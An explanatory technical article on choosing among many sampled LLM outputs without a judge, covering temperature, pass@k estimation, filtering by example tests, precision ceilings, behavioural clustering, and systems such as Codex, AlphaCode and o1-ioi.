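# Selecting candidate programs and answers by execution, filtering and majority vote

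## Many samples, one submission

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, usually with some randomness. Given the same programming problem twice, it will often write two different programs, and perhaps only one will work. Developers take advantage of this through repeated sampling, in which they generate dozens, thousands or even a million attempts at one task and submit one or a few. Each attempt is a *candidate*, and the rule for choosing which candidates to submit is the *selector*.

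A selector can be a person who reads the candidates or a second model that grades them. Selection is *judge-free* when no human or model rates the candidates' quality. For example, a developer can run candidate programs on tests, choose the most common final answer, or check formal proofs with a program. How well these methods can replace human choice depends on how often the candidates include a correct one, and how often the selector picks it when they do.

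### Where the differences come from

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The sampling temperature T enters just before that, when the software divides every score by T. For a token i with score z_i, the probability is

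p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If a model chooses between two tokens with scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 0.73 at temperature T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5 and 0.62 at T = 2. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one unlikely choice near the start can change the rest of the program.

At temperature T = 0, the software always picks the top-scoring token, which in theory gives the same text on every run, but in practice the text often varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to servers that process requests in batches of changing size, which slightly alters the arithmetic. Repeated sampling deliberately uses a temperature above zero to produce varied outputs.

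The best temperature depends on how many candidates you draw. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, reports that one of the smaller models did best at 0.2 with a single try and at 0.8 with a hundred. With a hundred tries only one needs to be right, so variety is worth some loss of average quality. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind's contest-programming system added more variety. It wrote half its candidates in Python and half in C++, and it put random topic tags and difficulty ratings into the prompt.

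Temperature can also determine which problems a model solves. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, describe a competition problem that a small model solved in 2 of 1,024 draws at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. Across four small models and five benchmarks, spreading the draws over many temperatures solved 7.3 percentage points more problems than 1,024 draws at one temperature. The spread used about twelve times as many draws, but when they gave one model 13,312 draws at a single temperature on one of those benchmarks, it solved no additional problems.

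### Counting successes: coverage, pass@k and n@k

*Coverage* is the share of tasks for which at least one of N candidates is correct. Programming benchmarks report the same quantity as pass@k, with k for the number of candidates. The obvious way to measure it is to draw k candidates per task and see whether any works, but the result swings a good deal from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues set out what became the standard estimator. Draw n candidates for a task, with n at least as large as k, count the c that are correct, and compute

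pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k candidates, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, there are 120 ways to pick three candidates from ten and 56 ways to pick three from the eight wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, which uses the observed success rate of 0.2, gives 0.49, but it is biased and comes out too low when averaged over many draws.

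On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one candidate per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure is the score of an oracle, which selects among the candidates using the benchmark's own grading tests. A programmer who asks an editor to complete a function has no such tests and wants one suggestion.

Li and colleagues therefore define a second measure, n@k, as the share of problems solved when a system draws k candidates but may submit only n of them. The selector may use only what a human contestant would see, such as the example tests in the problem statement, not the hidden tests. When n equals k, the system submits every candidate, so k@k equals pass@k and is the upper limit for any selector.

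By their figures, Codex solved 4.14% of the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, with one candidate submitted without selection. It solved 22.78% with one submission chosen from a thousand candidates using example tests, and 25.02% with all thousand submitted. Selection therefore achieved nearly all of the gain available from sampling, which is unusual.

### How coverage grew, and what selection made of it

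*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made repeated sampling a subject of its own. It drew up to 10,000 candidates per problem on two sets of school and competition mathematics, a set of formal proofs and a set of contest programs, and up to 250 per issue on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports and requests from software projects. Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one candidate, rose on all five. On SWE-bench Lite, a DeepSeek model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best system given a single attempt reached 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on contest programs. Over much of the range, each tenfold increase in samples raised coverage by a roughly similar amount. The exception was the Pythia family, which solved no contest problems in 10,000 tries.

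The comparison of 56% with 43% somewhat overstates the benefit of sampling because it assumes the selector can use the grading tests, which a developer fixing a new bug doesn't yet have.

The mathematics problems had no such tests, so Brown and colleagues had to try real selectors: a majority vote, the top score from a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. The selector that improved most over the same range went from 40.50% to 41.41%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) restates the result from the released samples, with the majority vote near 43% and coverage at 98%.

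The *selection gap* is the difference between coverage and the share of tasks for which the submitted candidate is correct. Here it is about 55 points. Iyengar writes the chance of success as the chance that a correct candidate exists times the chance that the selector picks it given that it exists. For MATH that is 0.98 times roughly 0.44. Drawing ten thousand samples brought the first factor close to its maximum but did little for the second, because a correct answer that turns up a few times in ten thousand cannot win a vote.

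The gap appears across quite different models and selectors. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured it on two public logs of sampled answers. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a more recent case from software, in which three models each attempted every issue in SWE-bench Verified once and a fourth model judged the attempts.

| Task and candidates | One candidate | Coverage | Selector | Submitted answer correct | Source |
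|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Codex-S (a further-trained Codex), 100 | 37.7% | 77.5% | highest average log-probability under the model | 44.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 10,000 | 27% | 98% | majority vote | about 43% | Iyengar |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 10,000 | 77% | 100% | majority vote | 87% | Bay and Yearick |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 256 | 27% | 88% | majority vote | 45% | Bay and Yearick |
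| SWE-bench Verified, three models, 3 | 76.1% | 84.4% | model judge | 78.2% | *LLM-as-a-Verifier* |

In every row, the selector beats a single candidate but closes less than half of the gap between that candidate and coverage. This gap shrinks as models improve. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) reports an average gap of 14.4 points between one sample and the coverage of 32, over six models and four mathematics benchmarks, with the largest gaps for small models on hard problems.

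Candidates for one task tend to succeed or fail together, so coverage grows more slowly than one would expect from the average success rate. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average, and if all problems were equally hard, ten tries would cover 96% of them. Iyengar finds that ten tries cover 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

The other caution is that a grader that looks only at the final answer counts lucky guesses as successes, and a large enough set of samples will contain some. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct grade-school answers and found over 90% of them sound. But on harder competition problems, Wu and colleagues looked at answers that first came out right only at very large sample counts, and a model judge found the reasoning behind them invalid. So at those sample counts, part of the selection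 gap consists of correct answers with invalid reasoning, which nobody should want selected.

### Four signals that need no judge

Judge-free selectors draw on four kinds of evidence, and each asks for something from people in advance.

- Given tests: the selector runs every program on the test cases that come with the task and discards those that fail. Someone must have written the test cases, each of which pairs an input with the output a correct program should give.
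- Agreement of outputs: the selector runs the programs on extra inputs whose correct outputs nobody has supplied, groups the programs that behave alike, and submits from the larger groups. People need only specify what a valid input looks like.
- Agreement of answers: the selector takes a majority vote, which here means returning the most frequent final answer even if it has less than half of the votes. People must settle on an answer format, such as a single number, so that software can tell when two answers match.
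- Proof: a proof checker accepts a candidate only if every step follows from formal rules. People must supply, or at least approve, a formal statement of the claim.

Test suites and proof checkers are *verifiers*, procedures that accept or reject one candidate at a time. A majority vote selects an answer without a verifier, since it can't judge a single answer on its own. A verifier can accept a wrong candidate, which is a *false positive*, or reject a correct one, which is a *false negative*.

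Both errors are common in widely used tests. Li and colleagues examined one accepted program for each of 50 APPS problems that one of their models had supposedly solved, and judged 60% of the programs to be false positives. The Codex figures on APPS therefore probably include many wrong programs counted as right. Brown and colleagues found the opposite error when they ran the test suites of 122 contest problems on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of the problems, some of those solutions failed. Some tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several, and others used inputs that the problem statement rules out. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had tests that could pass the same code on one run and fail it on another.

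If a system can keep sampling, false negatives mostly mean that it has to draw more samples. A correct program will eventually pass unless the test rejects every correct one. False positives are worse because the system submits them, which limits its success rate however many more samples it draws.

Judge-free selection excludes human ratings, reward models and model judges, but current systems use them and they make useful comparisons. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes running three to five agents in parallel on each task and having the same model choose among their results. This added 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified. On part of BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web, it closed about 70% of the gap between one attempt and the best of three. A model judge is attractive because it needs no test cases or formal statement, but it may share the blind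 spots of the model that wrote the candidates.

### What takes the place of reading

This affects human oversight because nobody can read all the candidates. AlphaCode drew up to a million programs for one problem. Even one candidate per task strains reviewers, and *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that requiring a human to read every line limits the whole process to the reviewers' speed. Whatever replaces that reading decides which program runs, so the people in charge have to know what it checks. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) followed a woman with no formal training in software engineering who built a working healthcare platform through coding agents. She could not review the code herself, so she relied on tests, monitors and reviewing agents, but she kept the final say over what went live. Her checks still sometimes misled her. Several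 backup monitors confirmed that the intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.

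## Filtering programs with the tests that come with the task

Programming contest problems come with a few worked examples, and the simplest way to select programs without a judge is to use these as test cases. Since the problem writer has already supplied the examples, a computer can filter a million programs with no further human work.

The Codeforces contest problem Backspace shows what information such a filter can use. A program receives two strings of letters and must determine whether you can produce the second by typing the first and pressing backspace in place of some of its letters. The problem statement includes one example with four pairs of strings and their answers, YES, NO, NO and YES. The program must finish within two seconds and use at most 256 megabytes of memory.

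### From program text to verdict

The selector first needs the test cases in a form it can use. Problem setters write them for human readers, so Li and colleagues wrote a script to extract them from the problem statements in APPS. The script failed to find any in fewer than 2% of the problems, including some in Russian, and some of the other problems had only one or two test cases.

Next, a C++ program has to compile, and a Python program has to have no syntax errors. For one AlphaCode model, 61.6% of the C++ candidates and 89.5% of the Python candidates passed this step.

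Running candidate programs is risky because nobody knows what they do. One could delete files, send data over the network or leave a process running. Chen and colleagues therefore ran Codex's programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that gives each program an imitation of the host computer's resources. Firewall rules blocked all network traffic except what the experiment needed.

Li and colleagues also applied each problem's time and memory limits. A time limit stops a program that would loop forever, and it should also reject algorithms that are too slow. Worked examples are poor at exposing slow algorithms. The Backspace problem allows strings of 100,000 letters, but the longest string in its example has six, so a program far too slow for the longest strings would still pass.

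The selector then compares what each program printed with the expected output, and discards the program if any test case fails.

Sometimes no candidate passes the tests, and AlphaCode then submitted nothing. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse a procedure that instead returns any one of the candidates. Submitting a rejected program makes sense if a wrong answer is not penalised, since the filter may have rejected a correct one. Iyengar reports an example from SWE-bench Verified in which the filter was a model judge, but the same reasoning applies to tests. There was only one candidate per issue, so the filter could not switch to a better one. Submitting every candidate resolved 32.5% of the issues, while submitting only those the judge approved resolved 25.1%.

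On other problems, far too many candidates pass the tests. The selector can then pick among them at random, or run them on further inputs and group them by behaviour, as the next section describes.

### Correct programs that fail

Comparing outputs is a common source of false negatives. If the expected output is YES and a program prints Yes, a character-by-character comparison rejects it, although the Backspace problem explicitly allows both. Li and colleagues ignored differences in capitals and spacing, and treated two decimal numbers as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001. This is too lenient for problems where capitals matter, but when they checked accepted programs by hand, they found no wrong program that had been accepted for this reason.

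Problems with several valid answers are harder to handle, because a task may ask for any sequence that meets some condition while the test case lists only one. Li and colleagues detected such problems using correct programs from human contestants. They assumed that a problem had more than one answer if those programs printed at least five different outputs for one test case, or if two different outputs each came from several people. About a quarter of their validation problems had more than one answer.

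They then treated the most common human output as the only correct one, which rejects correct programs that print something else. Accepting every output that any human program had printed kept these programs but also let in many more wrong ones. Someone can write a checker, a small program that tests whether an output meets the problem's stated conditions, but that takes human work for each problem.

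The same difficulty affected AlphaCode's contest results. For problems with several correct answers, Li and colleagues replaced the example output in the statement with the one that most human-written programs gave. A contestant could not have known that output, and the change affected about five of the problems AlphaCode solved.

Test suites also contain bugs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had to drop 28 tasks from an extended version of MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. On those tasks, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, usually because the routine that compared the outputs crashed on very large numbers.

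SWE-bench Lite also contains unstable tests, which can reject a correct program when their results depend on timing, the network or random numbers. If each of five tests independently fails a correct program 10% of the time, the program passes all five in only 59% of runs. Running each test three times and taking the majority result raises this to 87%. Rerunning the whole suite and accepting any clean pass is riskier, because a wrong program that passes occasionally also gets more chances.

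### AlphaCode's filter

Codex's developers had filtered a thousand programs per problem in this way, and in 2022 AlphaCode filtered up to a million. DeepMind trained AlphaCode's models, the largest with 41 billion parameters, on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on about 13,000 contest problems with correct and incorrect human solutions. For a new problem, the system sampled candidate programs, ran them on the example tests, discarded those that failed, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten. The limit of ten imitated the penalty contests give for wrong submissions.

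The filter removed over 99% of the candidates. With the largest model, an average of 0.73% passed, or about 7,300 out of a million, and on some problems tens of thousands were left. On roughly a tenth of the problems, no program passed. This share fell as the models grew, from 18% with the smallest to 8% with the largest.

Passing the example tests was much easier than solving the problem. The largest model found a program that passed them on 92% of the validation problems, but it solved only 31.8% of the problems with ten submissions drawn at random from the programs that passed. The validation problems had an average of 1.5 example tests, while grading used roughly 200. A program that guessed at random between the two possible answers in Backspace would get all four example answers right one time in sixteen.

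Large samples were nevertheless useful only with filtering. When Li and colleagues picked the ten submissions without it, the solve rate stayed flat however many candidates they drew. With filtering, the largest model's solve rate rose by a few points with each tenfold increase in candidates, from 16.9% with a thousand to 23.9% with ten thousand, 28.2% with a hundred thousand and 31.8% with a million.

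Li and colleagues also simulated entering ten Codeforces contests, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average, AlphaCode finished in the top 54.3% and made 2.4 submissions per solved problem. When they lifted the limit of ten submissions per problem, its ranking improved only to the top 48.8%, and the average number of submissions rose to 28.8. On one problem rated among the easiest, a run made 359 wrong submissions before a correct one.

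The Codex results on introductory APPS problems came much closer to the best possible. Li and colleagues also list the harder levels, for the version of Codex with 12 billion parameters:

| Codex 12B on APPS | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no filter | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| One submission, filtered from 1,000 | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% |
| Five submissions, filtered from 1,000 | 24.52% | 3.23% | 3.08% |
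| All 1,000 submitted | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |

A single filtered submission captured 89% of the available gain on the introductory problems, 70% on the interview problems and 94% on the competition problems. These figures are probably high partly because the grading tests in APPS are weak. If the grading tests miss the same mistakes as the examples, a program that passes the examples will usually pass the grading tests too, making the filter look better than it is.

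### The precision ceiling

A short formula shows how much a filter can achieve on one task. Suppose that a model writes a correct program with probability p, its solve rate. The filter accepts a correct program with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A random candidate is then both correct and accepted with probability

a = t · p

and it passes the filter, rightly or wrongly, with probability

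s = a + f · (1 − p)

Now draw N candidates, run the filter and submit one of the accepted programs at random. If the candidates are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − s)^N, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. An accepted program is correct with probability a/s, however many others passed beside it. Multiplying the two gives the chance of submitting a correct program:

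success = (a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves this result, and a version for several models at once, by giving each candidate a random arrival time. Picking at random among the accepted programs is then the same as picking the first accepted one to arrive, which is easier to calculate.

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s. This is the *precision ceiling*, the share of accepted programs that are correct, and no number of samples can raise success above it. Take a task that the model solves 1% of the time, with a filter that never rejects a correct program (t = 1):

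| Wrong programs accepted (f) | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100.0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 60.9% | 91.0% | 91% |
| 2% | 8.8% | 31.9% | 33.6% | 34% |

With ten samples, you could hardly tell the three filters apart. Iyengar shows that wrong acceptances can lower success by at most N times f, so a filter that seems to do no harm in a small trial may lower success a lot at a thousand samples.

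Here, a filter that rejects 98% of wrong programs still leaves about two wrong survivors for every correct one, because wrong programs outnumber correct ones by 99 to 1. The result depends on how f, the share of wrong programs that pass, compares with p, the share of all programs that are correct. If the model solves the task only once in 10,000 tries, even f = 0.1% means that at most 9% of survivors are correct. The hard tasks for which people want large samples therefore need the strictest tests.

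Submitting several programs helps a great deal if there is a reliable way to identify a correct one afterwards. At a ceiling of 34%, ten random picks from a large pool of survivors would include a correct program 98% of the time. AlphaCode had this advantage because the contest's hidden tests graded all ten submissions, but a programmer who wants to install one program does not have it.

The formula also shows that drawing more samples makes up for false negatives only when f is zero. If the filter accepts 2% of wrong programs and also rejects half of the correct ones, the ceiling in the example drops from 34% to 20%. A strict output comparison can therefore do harm that more samples can't undo, because it removes correct programs while some wrong ones stay in the pool.

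The calculation assumes that, for a given task, each candidate is correct and accepted independently of the others. This assumption fits fresh samples from an unchanged prompt fairly well, but not an agent that sees why its last attempt failed before it writes the next one. Iyengar also warns that duplicate and near-duplicate answers could bias the forecasts, especially for large samples.

Tasks also differ in difficulty, so one has to apply the formula to each task and then average the results. Putting the average solve rate into the formula can greatly overstate the ceiling. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks 50% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, with t = 1 and f = 1%. The average solve rate is about 25%, which would give a ceiling of 97%. The actual ceilings are 99% on the easy tasks and 9% on the hard ones, which average 54%.

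### Weaker models and the cost of a wrong program

Stroebl and colleagues measured these ceilings on real tests. They filtered programs with the original HumanEval or MBPP tests, then checked the accepted programs against HumanEval+ or MBPP+, which add many more test cases to the same tasks. They used at least 200 programs per task from each model for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. They took the share of accepted programs that also passed the larger suite as the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited samples.

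They found that weaker models had lower ceilings, and the relation was nearly linear across several model families. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the reference for a strong model. Many of the weaker models had ceilings below GPT-4o's success rate with a single unfiltered program, so they could never match that rate by sampling more.

Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, less than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and a small model wrote a program that also converted each one to a whole number. The program passed because the original tests used only whole numbers. Incorrect accepted programs also tended to follow instructions about naming, comments and line length less well than correct ones.

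In the formula, extra samples never reduce the chance of success. They can still leave you worse off, because a wrong program that passes may do harm, while accepting no program changes nothing. To study this, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct submission a value of 1 and each empty result a value of 0, and set the penalty for a wrong submission at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval task and went through them in 1,000 random orders, stopping each time at the first program that passed.

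When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. Across the experiments, the best limit was often below ten, even though making more attempts carried no penalty.

A simple model from their appendix shows why. It divides the tasks into easy ones, 58% of the total, which Llama 3.1 8B solves 87% of the time, and hard ones, which it solves 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and these are the chances that follow:

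| Attempt | Task is hard | A correct program passes | A wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| Second, after one rejection | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| Third, after two rejections | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt has a negative expected value, so it's best to stop after two. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, it's best to make only one attempt. If it does ten times as much, even the first attempt has a negative expected value, so it's best not to use the model for the task.

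How quickly this happens depends on the model. With extra attempts, the share of wrong submissions rose much more slowly for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, so their best limit on attempts was much higher when a wrong program was assumed to do little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also did not estimate how much harm a wrong program does in practice, which would differ greatly between a hobby script and a payment system.

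### What better tests can change

The obvious remedy is to write better tests. In the worked example, cutting f from 2% to 0.1% raised the ceiling from 34% to 91% with no change to the model. Stroebl and colleagues also conclude from their results that better tests are needed, and suggest treating verification as a research field with its own benchmarks.

Mukherjee and colleagues derive the same dependence in a different way. They treat selection as moving probability from the answers a model usually gives to the correct ones. The loss shrinks as t − f grows, which means the verifier is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. For a system that keeps drawing until something passes, with no binding limit on how far it may depart from the model's usual output, their loss is exactly 1 − a/s.

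A stricter filter also needs more samples. The expected number of draws before the first acceptance is 1/s, which in the example rises from about 34 to about 91. (These numbers match the two ceilings only because p is 1%.) The extra computing time is usually worthwhile, since a wrong program does more harm. Getting the tests is harder. Li and colleagues greatly reduced the wrong acceptances in their own dataset by altering existing inputs, but they relied on 30 correct solutions per problem to confirm what the new outputs should be, and a new task comes with none.

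Iyengar's measurements suggest that a few contest problems need better tests much more than the rest. He ran 80,403 distinct programs on the problems' public tests and then on the full suites. On most problems, no wrong programs passed the public tests, but on a few, a large share of them did. Finding those few problems first would therefore help anyone improving a test suite.

The same tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when the programs come from a stronger model. On HumanEval, Iyengar finds that the original tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. The rank correlation between model strength and this acceptance rate is 0.97 across 17 models, and it is nearly as high across ten models on MBPP. This is probably because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right, and a few simple tests rarely exercise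 the part that is wrong.

Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, although they found that weaker models have the bigger problem. The two results look inconsistent because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong.

A strong model's wrong programs can pass the tests more often than a weak model's, yet a smaller share of its accepted programs can be wrong, because it writes fewer wrong programs. To illustrate with invented solve rates, suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. Then about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only about 5% of its accepted programs are wrong.

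Iyengar studied verifiers that give a score instead of a pass-or-fail verdict. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models let through more wrong answers from the stronger of two Llama models than from the weaker one. The difference disappeared when he reset the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A pass-or-fail test suite has no passing score to adjust, so its users need to measure its error rates again whenever they change models.

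He also uses the formula to plan how to allocate a computing budget. His planner, SPLIT, estimates how p, t and f vary across tasks from a small pilot set whose correct candidates are already known. It then chooses which models to use, how many samples to draw and how much of the budget to use for checking. On new tasks, the best version of the planner for each setting came within 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

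The advantage is smaller for the kind of filter described here. On contest problems with real public tests, SPLIT fell 0.62 points short of the best plan and the rule of always using the strongest model fell 0.94 points short, a difference that could be due to chance. The rule's large losses came on mathematics problems with a simulated verifier, where small budgets were too small for even one sample from the strongest model.

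The formula also implies, perhaps more usefully, that once one program has passed, further samples for that task can't improve the odds of success, so a system that picks at random among accepted programs should stop there. In simulations based on the contest data, stopping at the first acceptance used 5 to 25% less computing, with about the same success rate. Using the saved computing on unsolved tasks, and choosing again which model to use after each rejection, raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average.

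Both methods still require knowing which programs are correct. The share of candidates that pass a filter gives an estimate of s, but s includes both correct and incorrect programs that pass. If 0.73% of the programs pass, anywhere from none to all of those may be correct. Estimating how many are correct requires checking a sample of them against a stricter standard than the filter.

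## Grouping programs by what they output

When thousands of programs pass the example tests, the filter cannot rank them. Developers can get more information by running the programs on further inputs and comparing their outputs, even without knowing the correct ones. If a problem has a single right answer and two programs give different answers, at least one is wrong.

Software engineers call this differential testing and use it to find bugs in compilers and database systems. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that candidates for one task suit it well because they all try to implement the same description.

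### The algorithm

Li and colleagues placed a grouping step after AlphaCode's filter, and most later systems follow the same outline:

1. Generate test inputs for the problem, without expected outputs. AlphaCode used a separate model, which its developers had trained to predict test inputs from problem descriptions.
2. Run every program that passed the filter on every input.
3. Record each program's *output signature*, the list of outputs, errors and timeouts it produced.
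4. Put programs with equal signatures into one *behavioural cluster*.
5. Rank the clusters from largest to smallest.
6. Submit one program from each cluster in that order. If submissions are left over after the smallest cluster, start again from the largest and choose programs not yet submitted.

Grouping stops the system from using several submissions on programs that do the same thing with different variable names, and this helps regardless of which cluster is correct. Correct programs must agree on every valid input, whatever algorithm they use. Ranking the clusters by size assumes that wrong programs, which can fail in many ways, scatter over many small clusters. Li and colleagues found that starting with the largest cluster worked best, and suggested this difference as a possible reason.

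The assumption fails if many programs make the same mistake. It is also less reliable for problems with several valid answers, where two correct programs may print different outputs and end up in different clusters.

### An example with eight programs

Take the task of finding the largest sum of a non-empty contiguous part of a list. For [2, −1, 3] the answer is 4, the sum of the whole list. For [−3, −1] it is −1, because the chosen part must contain at least one number. Suppose that eight candidates have passed an example test with the list [1, 2, 3]:

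| Programs | What they return | Output for [2, −1, 3] | Output for [−3, −1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | the correct sum | 4 | −1 |
| E, F, G | the correct sum, but 0 if every number is negative | 4 | 0 |
| H | the sum of all positive numbers | 5 | 0 |

With [2, −1, 3] as the only test input, the first seven programs form one cluster, and a random pick from it is correct four times in seven. Adding [−3, −1] splits those seven into a correct cluster of four and a wrong cluster of three, with H on its own, so the selector now submits a correct program.

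The second input alone would not have been enough. H also returns 0 for [−3, −1], so it would have joined E, F and G, leaving two clusters of four tied.

Suppose instead that the sample had contained three correct programs and four that return 0 for negative lists. The test inputs would separate the programs as well as before, but the largest cluster would be wrong, so a selector would need two submissions to succeed.

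Drawing more samples doesn't fix this. In a large sample, each cluster's share approaches the probability that the model writes a program with that behaviour. If those probabilities match the second example, 8,000 samples will contain about 4,000 programs with the error and 3,000 correct ones, and the wrong cluster will be the largest almost every time. The correct behaviour must be the most common if only one submission is allowed, but with ten submissions it only has to be among the ten most common.

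Choosing the largest cluster is therefore riskier than choosing at random from the surviving programs. Random choice succeeds 50% of the time in the first example and 38% in the second, while the largest cluster is right in the first and wrong in the second. The second selector lacks the fact that the answer for [−3, −1] is −1, which someone who understands the task could supply in seconds.

### Inputs that break the rules

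AlphaCode's input generator sometimes produced inputs that broke the limits in the problem statement, but Li and colleagues note that even invalid inputs can help to group programs. Suppose the task allows lists of up to 1,000 numbers and the generator produces one with 1,001, all negative. Most programs don't check the limit, so the input still separates the correct ones, which return a negative number, from the faulty ones, which return 0.

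An invalid input is more dangerous in a test case than when it has no expected output, because a correct program fails the test if it doesn't match the expected output.

Invalid inputs can still split the correct cluster, because the task doesn't define how programs should handle them. Given an empty list, programs A and B might crash while C and D return minus infinity. The correct programs would then form two clusters of two, and the three programs that return 0 would become the largest cluster.

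Test inputs, like worked examples, can also be too short to expose slow programs, which then join the same cluster as the fast ones. Longer test inputs can separate them, because a program that times out gets a different signature.

### What clustering added to AlphaCode

With 100,000 candidates per problem, clustering raised the solve rate of AlphaCode's largest model from 27.7% to 29.6% on the test set. All the results below allow ten submissions, and the rows without clustering choose them at random from the programs that passed the filter:

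| Model and problems | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, test set | 15.6% | 23.2% | 27.7% | not reported |
| the same, with clustering | 16.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% | not reported |
| 41 billion parameters, validation set | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| the same, with clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |
| 1 billion parameters, validation set | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
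| the same, with clustering | 12.2% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.4% |

On the validation set, the largest model did as well with 100,000 candidates and clustering as with a million and no clustering. Clustering didn't improve the small model's score at 1,000 candidates, but raised it by 4.2 points at a million. At 1,000 candidates, filtering left the small model with about six programs per problem on average, fewer than the ten allowed submissions, so there was often no need to choose among them. This can't fully explain the lack of improvement, because clustering raised the largest model's validation score by 4.1 points with the same number of candidates and a similar pass rate.

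Li and colleagues also compared these results with a perfect selector, and a large gap remained.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode built on Gemini models. About 5% of the programs it generated passed the example tests, leaving an average of 50,000 per problem. The system grouped these by their outputs and kept only the ten largest clusters. A fine-tuned Gemini model then estimated how likely each remaining program was to be correct, and the system submitted the top-scoring program from each cluster. Selection therefore depended on a judge model as well as on cluster size.

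AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 contest problems, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. The report doesn't separate the effects of clustering and scoring, but better candidates probably account for much of the improvement, since AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples to match AlphaCode with a million. When human programmers specified extra properties for the filter to check, AlphaCode 2's estimated ranking rose from the 85th percentile of contestants to above the 90th.

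### OpenAI at the informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual programming contest for school students. Each problem has several subtasks with their own points, and contestants may submit up to 50 times per problem. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a system that entered the 2024 contest under the same rules as the human contestants. The system generated 10,000 programs for each subtask.

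OpenAI had the model write programs to generate random test inputs and other programs, called validators, to check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. The system kept inputs that at least 75% of the validators accepted, collecting 256 per subtask. A few faulty validators therefore do no harm, but a misreading shared by most of them would still affect which inputs are kept. Programs whose outputs matched on all 256 inputs went into one cluster.

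To rank the clusters, o1-ioi scored each program using a learned scoring function, errors on the generated inputs, and failures on the public tests. The last two come from execution alone. A cluster's score was the average over its programs, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it. The number of programs in the cluster was not a factor. OpenAI tuned the weights by simulating the submission process on problems from earlier years.

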